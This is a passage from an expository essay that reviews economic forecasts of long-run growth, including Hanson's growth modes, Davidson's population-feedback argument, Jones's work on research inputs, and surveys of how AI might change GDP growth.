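In this scenario, AI would have to add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth to return it to 2 percent, because American GDP per person has grown by a little under 1.3 percent a year since 2007. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, list several estimates of what AI could add to annual TFP growth. Daron Acemoglu's is about 0.07 points, Filippucci, Gal and Schief's is 0.25 to 0.6, and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.5 to 1.3. Acemoglu's figure is far too small to restore the old trend, while the top of Aghion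 and Bunel's range would push growth above 2 percent, though probably only for a time unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

The scenario is hard to test. If growth is 2 percent in 2040, AI may have offset a slowdown, or it may have made little difference to an economy that would have grown at 2 percent anyway. The scenario also depends on inventions continuing to arrive at about the right rate, but doesn't explain why they would.

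Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible, and it is not his own forecast. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and thinks growth could eventually explode. But he agrees with the business-as-usual view that this will be slow, because electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

### What forecasters expect

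Most economists surveyed expect growth close to the historical trend. In a survey of experts that Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published in 2018, the average forecast for growth in world GDP per person up to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. All the experts thought it 90 percent likely that growth would average less than 5 percent.

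Davidson gives good reasons not to rely too heavily on these answers. The organisers showed the experts growth data for 1900–2000 and first asked them about recent American growth, but gave them nothing on the acceleration of earlier centuries or on advanced AI. It isn't surprising that the experts then predicted another century of fairly steady growth. They also rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average.

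Karger and colleagues' survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, focused on AI. The final sample contained 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents received historical data and took about eight hours on average. They forecast American GDP growth first without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, and then assuming that progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid.

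In the "rapid" scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks and do them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, describes systems that create game-changing technologies by themselves and perform at the level of highly competent chief executives. The scenario specifies what AI can do but not how widely firms use it. The economists gave it a 14 percent chance on average, compared with 47 percent for moderate progress and 39 percent for slow.

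The table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2045–2049, overall | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5 percent | 3.0 percent | 3.7 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 4.0 percent |
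| General public | 2.4 percent | 2.8 percent | 3.5 percent | 4.5 percent |

These forecasts are for total GDP. If population keeps growing at 0.6 percent a year, the economists' overall forecast implies growth of 1.9 percent per person, almost exactly the historical rate. If population growth slows, as most demographers expect, the forecast for the 2040s implies that growth per person will speed up slightly. The economists are somewhat more optimistic than government agencies and private forecasters, who typically expect total growth of 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

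Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects growth to rise by only one percentage point, so economists' confidence in the trend doesn't rest mainly on doubts about AI. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. A 2025 Clark Center survey they cite found that leading economists broadly agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

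The consensus gives some support to the view that 2 percent growth will persist, but it is not independent of the historical record. The economists cited historical base rates and the slow spread of earlier technologies among their reasons, so their forecasts are largely based on the same 150-year trend. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and the economists who took part were younger and less cited than those who did not. Weighting the answers to correct for differences in experience and location changed the results little.

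Medians also don't show how likely forecasters think a jump in growth is. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of enormous growth by 2050, and otherwise expects the trend to continue, will still give a median close to the trend. Under rapid progress, the economists' 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s was 7 percent, and the AI professionals' was 9.3 percent. Some of the AI professionals forecast growth well above 10 percent.

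### Steady growth between jumps

In the economist Robin Hanson's theory, both steady growth and enormous jumps are normal. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) describes two million years of world output as a few long periods, called modes, each with its own constant growth rate. In a draft from May 2000, Hanson fitted the output estimates with a sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best curve with continuously accelerating growth had an average error of 10 percent and implied infinite output in 2004.

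| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part of output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson thinks the mode with a 58-year doubling time probably appears only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum to fit. The rates are for total world output, so the industrial rate of 4.7 percent a year includes population growth and catch-up growth as well as growth at the frontier.

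Hanson argues that only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history altered the growth rate. Some industry is nearly always growing much faster than the whole economy, but such industries usually slow down as the size of the economy begins to limit them. Very rarely, one transforms the economy so thoroughly that it keeps growing fast even after it makes up most of output. Electricity and computers could therefore be hugely important without changing the growth rate.

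Growth statistics would give little warning of a jump to a faster growth mode. Suppose an economy grows at 3 percent a year, except for one sector that doubles every year and makes up a thousandth of output. Total growth is 3.1 percent, a difference nobody would notice. Five years later it is 5.6 percent, and after ten years it is about 45 percent. In Hanson's illustration, which has a much faster new mode, growth is almost unchanged in 2040 and 6 percent above its usual rate in 2041 (about 5 percent instead of 4.7). Within six more years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

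Hanson tested his approach much as Jones had. The sum of four exponentials, fitted only to data up to 1900, implies that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The close match is impressive because growth was faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, so continuing the nineteenth-century rate would have given too low a figure.

Hanson's simpler model explains steady modern growth better than the version he preferred, in which modes can blend into each other gradually. With data up to 1900, the preferred version gives only a 22-fold increase. With all the data, it has industry overtaking the older economy only in 2020, and output eventually doubling every 6.3 years, or growing by almost 12 percent a year, whereas Davidson put world growth at about 3 percent in 2021.

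The timing and size of the next jump are even more uncertain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as one of the other three modes in the table, it ends in 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on the mode, and the first of those dates has passed without a jump. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message, Hanson (1998) expected the next mode's doubling time to be between one month and four years. By May 2000 his preferred model gave one to two weeks or slightly more, and the final version that December described it in days. Two or three past transitions are too few to estimate these numbers precisely.

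Hanson and the people who expect 2 percent growth to persist both think that the growth rate was stable over the past century and that even very important inventions did not change it. Another few decades of steady growth would make those who believe in a lasting trend more confident in it. In Hanson's model, however, a mode ends after a certain amount of growth, so every doubling of world output brings the next jump closer.

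### A trend without a known cause

The main objection to the stable-mode view is that nobody is sure why growth has been 2 percent, which makes it hard to know when the trend will end. An economist in 1700 with perfect records would have seen thousands of years of very slow growth, and a forecast of more of the same would have been badly wrong about the next two centuries. Hanson similarly thinks his own predictions are no more fantastic than accurate predictions of earlier transitions would have seemed beforehand. David Roodman points out in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that history contains other slowdowns, each of which ended with a burst of innovation.

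Davidson builds on this in what he calls the "ignorance story." Growth has increased greatly several times for reasons we don't fully understand, so 120 steady years aren't enough to rule out another increase.

A forecast can still succeed without an explanation, as it did for the economist in Jones's exercise, who had no theory of growth. Davidson gives the steady trend more weight for the near future because its data are more recent and more reliable. He gives more weight to the older acceleration as the forecast gets longer.

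The smoothness of the trend also has a plausible explanation. Nintil compares a technology to a mine, which yields more and more at first and then runs down. American oil production seemed to be following this pattern until fracking in effect opened a new mine. If many technologies rise and fade at different times, their ups and downs partly cancel and total growth is fairly smooth. If inventions arrived in large clusters, growth would swing widely. Productivity growth has varied, so Nintil concludes that reality is somewhere between these two cases. This explains why growth is steady better than it explains why the rate is 2 percent, and growth would not stay smooth if one technology were large enough to outweigh all the others.

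Another reply is that the trend has continued through large changes in schooling, investment, research and taxes, so its unknown cause must be fairly robust. It has been robust to those changes, but people did most of the research throughout, so we can't tell from the record what would happen if they no longer did.

Finally, other measures might show signs of a jump before total output does. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Someone who noticed this could have guessed at the growth rate of the industrial economy long before it arrived. But such signals are hard to tell from false alarms. Hanson's modern candidate was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades when he wrote, and the growth rate of the whole economy has not yet risen to match.

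## The view that an older acceleration was interrupted

Davidson thinks the steady growth at the frontier needs explaining, because growth had been speeding up for thousands of years before it began. In the estimates he uses, world output first grew by more than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, by more than 0.3 percent around 1400, and by more than 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took over 6,000 years and the second about 500. If the pattern had continued, growth would have reached 30 percent a year within decades, but the growth rate stopped rising in the twentieth century. He thinks economic growth sped up because it increased the number of people who could have new ideas, and that this ended when richer families began to have fewer children.

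### From output to people to ideas

Before the Industrial Revolution, better harvests led mainly to more people, some of whom came up with further improvements. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if higher output leads to more of it. Before about 1880 this was true of every main input except land. People put part of their output into tools and buildings, and the rest fed a larger population, which came up with more ideas that everyone could use at the same time.

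AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the world economy and population. Such growth is hyperbolic. If the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next three take 500, 250 and 125 years, and an infinite number of doublings fit into 2,000 years. Davidson doesn't take the infinity literally. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but an equation can still be accurate until then.

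Some historical evidence supports the claim that more people produce more ideas. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. The more people a region had in 10,000 BC, the more advanced its technology was in 1500. Two rankings of five regions would match perfectly by chance only 1 time in 120. But the regions differed in more than population, and Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

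### Why the acceleration stopped

Around 1880, birth rates in developed countries began to fall even though incomes were rising, a change known as the demographic transition. Theorists disagree about the cause. In a 2001 model by Jones, people have fewer children once they are rich enough. In a 2000 model by Oded Galor and David Weil, fast technological progress leads parents to have fewer children and educate them more. Population kept growing, in the models and in the real world, but extra output no longer made it grow faster.

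Richer countries could still turn output into more capital and more research. A simplified version of David Roodman's growth model, which Davidson analyses, shows why this was not enough. With his values for the exponents, the model's equation for output is roughly:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.5 × W^0.1

W is a fixed amount of land, and the other letters stand for output, technology, capital and labour as before. Research receives a constant share of output. Evidence from twentieth-century research suggests that after technology improves by 1 percent, research spending must be about 4 percent higher to keep technology growing at the same rate. A 1 percent rise in output therefore supports about a 0.25 percent rise in technology.

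Suppose output rises by 1 percent, and everything that depends on output rises in step. Before 1880, the extra capital adds 0.4 percent to output, the extra people add 0.5 percent, and the better technology adds 0.25 percent. The total is 1.15 percent, which is more than the original 1 percent, so growth speeds up. After 1880, higher output no longer adds people, so the total is only 0.65 percent. Each round of growth then leads to a smaller one, and growth dies away unless something else sustains it, such as population growth that doesn't depend on output.

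The table repeats the calculation for three estimates of how fast research gets harder. The first comes from Roodman's fit to world output since 10,000 BC, the second from the same method applied to data since AD 1000, and the third from twentieth-century research. A total above 1 means growth accelerates.

| Extra research needed after technology improves by 1 percent | Total if output creates more people | Total if it does not |
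|---|---|---|
| 0.8 percent | 2.15 | 1.65 |
| 2.3 percent | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 4 percent | 1.15 | 0.65 |

Davidson concludes that growth stopped accelerating more because birth rates fell than because ideas became harder to find. In the model, if higher output had kept leading to more people, growth would have kept accelerating unless the figure in the first column was above 10. Without that link, growth would have kept accelerating only if the figure was below about 1.7. Both of the more recent estimates lie between these limits, so whether growth kept accelerating depended on whether higher output still led to more people.

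The first row is a problem for this argument. If research had stayed as easy as the 12,000-year data imply, growth would have kept accelerating even after birth rates fell. Davidson answers that 120 years without acceleration are strong evidence against such a low figure for modern times, and that the 12,000-year estimate may reflect one-off gains, such as better institutions for research. That is plausible, but it means that lower birth rates would not have stopped the acceleration unless research had also become harder.

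Another objection is that population and research effort have both grown several times over since 1880, yet economic growth is no faster. Davidson replies that diminishing returns would lead us to expect this, since in the semi-endogenous model, research effort growing at a steady rate only keeps economic growth constant. Economic growth speeds up only if research effort grows at an increasing rate, as it would if output still determined the size of the population.

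The reply answers the objection, but it also means the twentieth century can't confirm the older part of the story, because the feedback was not operating then. Population growth also doesn't explain the whole 2 percent. In the model above, if the population grows by 1 percent a year, output grows by only 1.4 percent, or 0.4 percent per person. Davidson cites a 2014 paper in which John Fernald and Charles Jones attribute 58 percent of growth since 1950 to the rising share of people doing research, and another 20 percent to education. These limits qualify his credence of about 75 percent that population growth ultimately explains the steady period. That credence is about the past, and he is much less sure that growth will accelerate again.

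### Machines in place of people

If the acceleration stopped because output no longer created more workers and researchers, it could resume if people learned to build machines that do the same work. Davidson imagines a company announcing robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. Firms could then spend their output on more robots, which would produce more goods and do more research, and the research would improve the robots. In the calculation above, machines would do the work of labour as well as capital, so a 1 percent rise in output would again lead to a further rise of 1.15 percent.

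Ordinary machines don't have this effect, because people have to run them. An AI system that replaced both a laptop and its user would remove that limit. He mentions other ways to turn output into people or their equivalent, including artificial wombs and computer emulations of human brains.

How much human work machines would have to replace depends on the model. In the equation above, 1 percent more capital would have to raise output by more than 0.75 percent, compared with 0.4 percent now. In a competitive economy these numbers are also capital's share of national income. Davidson reports that capital's share rose by only about 5 percent in 20 years, so a simple extrapolation puts the threshold decades away. He gives this extrapolation little weight, because more general models have no such threshold. In those models, growth can take off once firms can keep raising output by adding machines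 alone, even if people remain useful. He gives the most weight to models of individual tasks, where growth depends on how quickly AI automates them and where tasks that nobody can automate may hold back growth.

Automating research alone might not be enough to sustain faster growth. If machines did all the research but people still made all the goods, higher output would fund more research machines. But under one well-known estimate of diminishing returns, a 1 percent increase in research raises technology, and therefore output, by only about 0.3 percent, so growth would jump while firms were automating research and then fade. Davidson expects a larger effect, mainly because automated researchers could work out how to automate the production of goods as well. He also notes that diminishing returns have been much milder in computer hardware and machine-learning software, the two fields most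 important for making more AI. If those estimates continue to hold, the number of AI systems could grow ever faster even while research in general gets harder.

None of this settles how fast growth would be, since the older feedback took thousands of years to have much effect. If machines do all the work and technology stands still, the growth rate in these models is:

growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − rate at which capital wears out

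If a quarter of output is invested, capital is worth three years' output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, the economy grows only about 3 percent a year. For growth to reach 30 percent, machines would have to produce output equal to their own cost about every nine months. Growth therefore depends heavily on how cheap the machines are. Davidson cites a 2001 model by Hanson in which computers take over all human work while their productivity doubles every two years, and growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent a year.

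Regulation, scarce materials and slow physical experiments might also get in the way. Davidson still put the chance at more than one in three that robots like these would bring growth above 30 percent. He is in one sense claiming that AI would be different from earlier inventions, because the return on AI research would be far higher than that on research over the past century, but he also expects output to once again create the labour that produces more output.

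### Random pause or broken link

Roodman's view of the slowdown differs from Davidson's. He fitted one equation to 12,000 years of world output and let growth vary randomly around it. Nothing in the equation represents falling birth rates, so slow growth since 1970 appears in it as bad luck, and it implies that the acceleration will resume without any particular trigger. Davidson would trust the equation only if more output led to more labour.

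The size of the current slowdown supports Davidson's view that something systematic changed, though Davidson treats it as only weak evidence. World output grew 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020 without growth speeding up. It grew only 1.7-fold in an earlier slowdown, from 200 BC to AD 1000, and not at all between 1200 and 1400. At the frontier, growth stopped accelerating around 1900, and output has since risen 10- to 15-fold. Earlier slowdowns lasted longer, but the economy never grew this much during one of them. If something systematic did change, the fact that earlier slowdowns ended is little reason to expect this one to end by itself.

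The date of the interruption depends on the economy in question. *1960* (2019), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, looks at how long the world economy took to double. Doubling times shrank until around 1960, along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. The later date makes sense for the world as a whole, because poorer countries were beginning to catch up and still had high birth rates. Alexander concludes, much as Davidson does, that people lost the ability to turn money into researchers and that AI might restore it.

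Holden Karnofsky makes the same argument but is more cautious about the history. *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, describes past data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, an interpretation he is far from confident in. His support is not independent of Davidson's or Roodman's, because all three worked at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Karnofsky prompted Davidson's investigation.

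### Whether there was an acceleration to interrupt

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that growth was accelerating for thousands of years. He agrees that it sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. He thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth explains the evidence at least as well. Most of the early data are very poor. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, for example, seem to derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The best-grounded data sets that Garfinkel examined, if anything, conflict mildly with hyperbolic growth.

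He also criticises the theory, because he thinks Kremer's model overstates how much premodern growth came from new ideas and may no longer predict hyperbolic growth with more recent estimates of one key number. The earlier calculation has a similar weakness. It gives land a weight of only 0.1, whereas Kremer thought the weight could be as high as a third. In Kremer's model, with land at a third and modern estimates of diminishing returns, a 1 percent rise in output leads to a further rise of 0.99 percent, so growth just fails to accelerate. Research may have been easier in ancient times, but the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure well.

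In his reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that the population estimate for AD 1 could easily be wrong by enough to erase the apparent acceleration between the years before and after it. But he argues that the longer pattern remains, and that continuous acceleration is a simpler theory than a series of separate growth rates. He adds that growth rose over several centuries after 1500, the period with the best data, which is what continuous acceleration predicts. However, a single transition could also have taken centuries, which weakens this evidence. Davidson accepts that a slow change between 1500 and 1900 would fit the data. Roodman's results give this explanation some support, because growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than he expected from his equation.

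If Garfinkel is right, the case for faster growth through AI mainly loses its historical precedent. It would then rest on modern growth models, which predict acceleration when machines replace labour, regardless of ancient growth rates. Nobody has tested those models under such conditions, and Davidson himself considers the weak evidence for them a partly convincing objection.

### Slower growth since the 1960s

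The growth rate of world output has fallen by nearly half since the 1960s, rather than just holding steady. The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks this makes a return to acceleration less likely. His *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* plots the growth rate against doublings of the world economy instead of years. This makes the decline look more significant, because the economy has doubled more than once since its growth rate peaked.

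Slower population growth explains some of the decline but probably not all of it. World population growth has fallen by about one percentage point since the 1960s, and output growth by about two. Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, also points to slowing innovation, the approaching end of Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), slower growth in supercomputing power, and technologies that can't become many times more efficient. A good electric motor, for instance, already converts about 90 percent of its electricity into motion.

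Some of this is compatible with Davidson's account. If ideas get harder to find, innovation per person should fall, and it could keep falling while a rapidly growing number of machine researchers raised total innovation. The efficiency limits are also less decisive than they sound, since much growth comes from new products, such as the aeroplane, rather than from better versions of old ones, such as a more efficient steam engine.

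The slowdown in computing is harder to dismiss, because the feedback Davidson describes depends on turning output into more AI. If chips stop improving, firms can still build more chip factories, but these take materials, energy and time. Better software could also make each chip do more. Vinding doubts that more factories and better software would be enough to produce explosive growth, and expects the growth rate to keep declining gradually.

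## The view that frontier growth will slow as research inputs stop growing

Vinding bases his forecast of a gradual decline largely on trends in technology. Jones reached a similar forecast by asking what had kept growth at 2 percent. In 2002 he argued that growth had held steady because Americans spent more and more years in school and rich countries put an ever larger share of their workers into research. Neither trend can continue forever, and when both stop, he expects growth to fall considerably, until only population growth sustains it.

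In 1940, fewer than a quarter of American adults had finished high school and about 5 percent had completed four years of college. By 1993, more than 80 percent had finished high school and more than 20 percent had completed four years of college. The share of American workers doing research and development roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, though it was still only a little over 0.75 percent. Yet the growth rate barely changed, as Jones's earlier tests had found.

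Jones explains that growth can be steady without being sustainable. For example, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output could raise that share by 1 percent each year, to 20.2 percent, then 20.4 percent, and so on. If the exponent on capital is one third, this adds about half a percentage point to annual growth. The growth rate would stay constant for decades, but the share would reach 100 percent after about 160 years. Once it stopped rising, growth would fall back to the rate of technological progress. Jones calls this a constant growth path, as opposed to a balanced growth path, which could last indefinitely.

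### What growth since 1950 consisted of

To see how much of American growth was of this temporary kind, Jones broke down the growth of output per hour as follows, leaving aside small effects from capital and from workers moving into research:

growth = 7 percent × years of schooling added per year + γ × growth of the research share + γ × growth of the workforce

The 7 percent is a standard estimate of how much an extra year of school raises a worker's productivity. The number γ, which is λ/β in the earlier notation, is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. Because ideas cross borders, Jones measured research effort by the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain.

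Between 1950 and 1993, the average schooling of American adults rose by 0.09 years each year, which contributed 0.63 percentage points to annual growth. The number of researchers in the five countries grew by 4.8 percent a year. About 3.6 points of that came from a rising share of workers in research and 1.2 points from a growing workforce. With γ at 0.27, the rising share contributed 0.97 points to annual economic growth and the growing workforce contributed 0.32 points.

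In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) extended the exercise to 2007 with a different measure of workers' skills. The table gives both results in percentage points a year, with each component's share of growth in brackets.

| Source of growth in output per hour | Jones, 1950–1993 | Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling and skills | 0.6 (32 percent) | 0.4 (20 percent) |
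| Larger share of workers in research | 1.0 (49 percent) | 1.2 (58 percent) |
| Larger workforce | 0.3 (16 percent) | 0.4 (21 percent) |
| Everything else | 0.1 (3 percent) | about 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only workforce growth can continue indefinitely, so the long-run growth rate is 0.3 or 0.4 percent a year. At those rates income takes roughly 230 or 175 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. Even these rates may be too high, because Jones assumes that the workforce of the leading countries keeps growing at 1.2 percent a year.

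The figures are less precise than they look. Jones chose the value of γ that makes the components add up exactly to measured growth, so the breakdown could not have left anything unexplained. When he estimated γ separately, from trends in research and productivity, he got values from 0.05 to 0.33. At the low end, the breakdown leaves more than half of growth unexplained. The figures also depend slightly on how skills are measured. In another draft of their paper, Fernald and Jones used an official index of the make-up of the workforce, and attributed 0.3 points to skills and 0.5 to the growing workforce.

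Given these doubts, the conclusion that population growth plays a small role is more secure than the exact split. Population growth accounts for no more than about a fifth of growth for any γ in Jones's range. If a quarter of growth came from something outside the model, schooling and the rising research share would still account for at least 60 percent of total growth.

Another way to check the result is to start from the return on research spending. Studies that Jones cites put the return to society at 20 to 50 percent a year, and Americans spent 2 to 2.5 percent of GDP on research. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.4 to 1.25 percentage points, or 0.6 to 1.9 in the table's units. Jones's total for research, 1.3 points, lies within the latter range. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics preferred an estimate of only 0.2 points, partly because it assumed that knowledge from research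 loses almost 9 percent of its value every year. Many studies with low estimates also leave out federally funded research. Jones admits that his own estimate is at the upper end of published estimates.

Fernald and Jones show that years of schooling rose rapidly from one generation to the next until about the generation born in 1950, then more slowly, and have stopped rising among the most recent generations in their data. Workers' average schooling keeps rising for a time afterwards, as older and less educated people retire. Fernald (2016) expects workers' skills to add notably less to output per hour than they used to. Robert Gordon's forecast of slow growth is also partly based on schooling levelling off. People could study for longer, especially if they live longer, but a rise of about a year per decade would be hard to repeat.

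### Why research has to keep growing

Research is the larger part of the argument. If a fixed number of researchers could keep technology improving at a constant percentage rate, as in Romer's model, then growth would continue even after the share of people in research stopped rising. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by measuring research productivity:

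research productivity = growth rate of technology ÷ effective number of researchers

They estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, which is growth of about 35 percent a year. By the time of the study, keeping this up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by 6.8 percent a year. It fell by about 5 percent a year in crop breeding and at a similar rate in the treatment of cancer and heart disease, and it fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they examined. In the published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) conclude that ideas are getting harder to find in every area they look at.

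For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity, meaning TFP growth per unit of research effort, fell by a factor of 41. Even if TFP growth had stayed constant, the rise in effort would have cut research productivity by a factor of 23. Slower TFP growth accounts for the rest. The aggregate figure therefore restates Jones's 1995 observation that more research had not brought faster growth. The studies of chips, crops and diseases add something new by showing the same decline within narrow fields, where the invention of entirely new products can't explain it.

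These results also give an estimate of β, the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology improves by 1 percent. The published estimate for the whole economy is 3.1, assuming λ is 1. This is roughly 5.1 divided by 1.6, because research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year while technology improved by about 1.6 percent. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year while technology improved by 35 percent, which gives a β of only about 0.2. Chip research became harder quickly because chips improved so quickly, even though each 1 percent improvement made further progress only slightly harder.

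Bloom and colleagues also cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, which suggests that research has become harder partly because people now have to learn more before they can add anything new. Inventors are older when they get their first patent, and research teams have grown. Clancy reviews this literature in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and finds that, across varied fields, further improvement takes more and more research.

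### Disputes over the evidence

Part of the disagreement is about what "harder" means. An OECD chapter gives the example of American corn, whose yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year between 1980 and 2008 while the amount of agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Researchers added as many bushels each year at the end as at the beginning. But as yields rose from about 100 bushels to 150, that gain fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent, which Bloom and colleagues would count as falling research productivity. The definition matters little for this forecast, because percentage growth slowed while research stayed constant.

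Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu raise a different problem, that the people who become researchers may have changed. If those best suited to research go into it first, each expansion brings in people less suited to it. The average researcher then achieves less even if ideas are no harder to find, and counting researchers overstates the growth of research effort.

This would make the forecast somewhat less gloomy. Jones calculated that if the research share had grown only half as fast as measured, population growth would account for 25 percent of past growth instead of 16. Long-run growth would then be about 0.5 percent a year rather than 0.3. He also considered this possibility because firms may have started to report as research what their employees had previously done informally. If the best candidates are already in research, however, recruiting many more people will raise research output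 less than proportionally.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed the patents of American firms over 46 years and found that researchers had become more productive at patenting. The link between a firm's patents and its growth was fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patenting declined.

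Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can file more of them without inventing more. The two papers also conflict less than their titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage, and they acknowledge that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Still, the finding weakens the case for predicting future growth from past research. If something outside research has been holding the economy back, growth could recover without a larger research effort once that obstacle is gone. Until then, growth could stay low even if research expands.

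These objections cast more doubt on how far growth would fall than on whether it would fall. None of them is evidence that a fixed number of researchers has been enough to keep the whole economy growing at 2 percent.

### Why the decline could take decades

Suppose research effort has been growing by 4 percent a year, and that growth rate drops to 1 percent because schooling and the research share have levelled off. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the semi-endogenous formula implies that technology growth eventually falls from about 1.3 percent a year to about 0.3 percent. The table shows how long this takes.

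| Years after the change | Growth of technology, percent a year | Level of technology compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | the same |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2 percent lower |
| 25 | 0.8 | 8 percent lower |
| 50 | 0.6 | 21 percent lower |
| 100 | 0.5 | 48 percent lower |

Growth does not drop at once, because the existing researchers are still at work. As progress slows, the difficulty of finding new ideas also rises more slowly, so growth declines more gradually.

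Jones made a similar calculation for an economy in which the research share stops rising while population grows by 1 percent a year. With mid-range values for the exponents, productivity growth takes about 26 years to fall halfway to its long-run rate. Other plausible values give anything from 3 to 82 years. He also calculated that if the research share had stopped rising in 1950, productivity fifty years later would have been between 17 and 32 percent below its trend.

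The decline may also be slow to begin. Fewer than 1 in 100 workers are researchers by the official definition, so many more people could in principle become researchers. A research share of 0.8 percent that grew by 3.6 percent a year would take about 70 years to reach 10 percent. Money and talent would probably run short before then, and Fernald and Jones expect the share in developed countries to rise more slowly than it has, but nobody can predict even to within a decade when it will stop rising.

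This makes the theory even harder to test. Another 20 years of growth near 2 percent would not refute it if the research share kept rising, and a slowdown could have some other cause. A better test would be whether growth stays near 2 percent in a period when research effort worldwide has clearly stopped growing. The leading economies have not had such a period since 1950.

The United States has exhausted a temporary source of growth before, and growth did not fall. The economic historian Paul David found that much of the country's growth in the nineteenth century came from a rising rate of investment, which could not continue indefinitely either. When the rate stopped rising, schooling and research sustained growth instead. Jones accepts that something similar could happen again, though one precedent doesn't show that a new source of growth will always replace the old one.

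### If population shrinks

All these calculations assume that population keeps growing. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones considers what happens if it shrinks, as it eventually would if women everywhere had fewer than about two children on average. In that case, growth gradually falls to zero rather than settling at a lower rate, and living standards stagnate as the population shrinks.

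The reason is that a shrinking population can do only a limited amount of research in all of future history. If the number of researchers falls by 0.5 percent a year, the work they and their successors will ever do adds up to 200 years of research at today's level. With η for the rate at which research effort shrinks and g for today's growth rate of technology, the final level is:

final technology ÷ today's technology = (1 + β × g / (λ × η))^(1/β)

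If technology starts out growing by 1.33 percent a year, β is 3, and research effort shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, technology levels off at 9^(1/3), or about 2.1, times its present level. If research effort shrinks by 1 percent a year, the limit is about 1.7 times. With a constant number of researchers there is no limit, but growth keeps slowing.

This result does not depend on ideas getting harder to find. In Romer's model, where β is zero, technology would still stagnate, though only after rising about 14-fold in the first example. Jones also finds that policies to raise the birth rate may come too late to take the economy off the path to stagnation, even if a government eventually adopts the best possible policy.

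The United Nations does not project such a collapse before 2100. In its 2024 projections, world population rises from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slips to about 10.2 billion by the end of the century. Population growth averages roughly 0.4 percent a year until the peak. If research effort grew at that rate and β were 3, technology would eventually improve by only about 0.13 percent a year. The projections therefore suggest that growth will slow this century but not reach Jones's limit.

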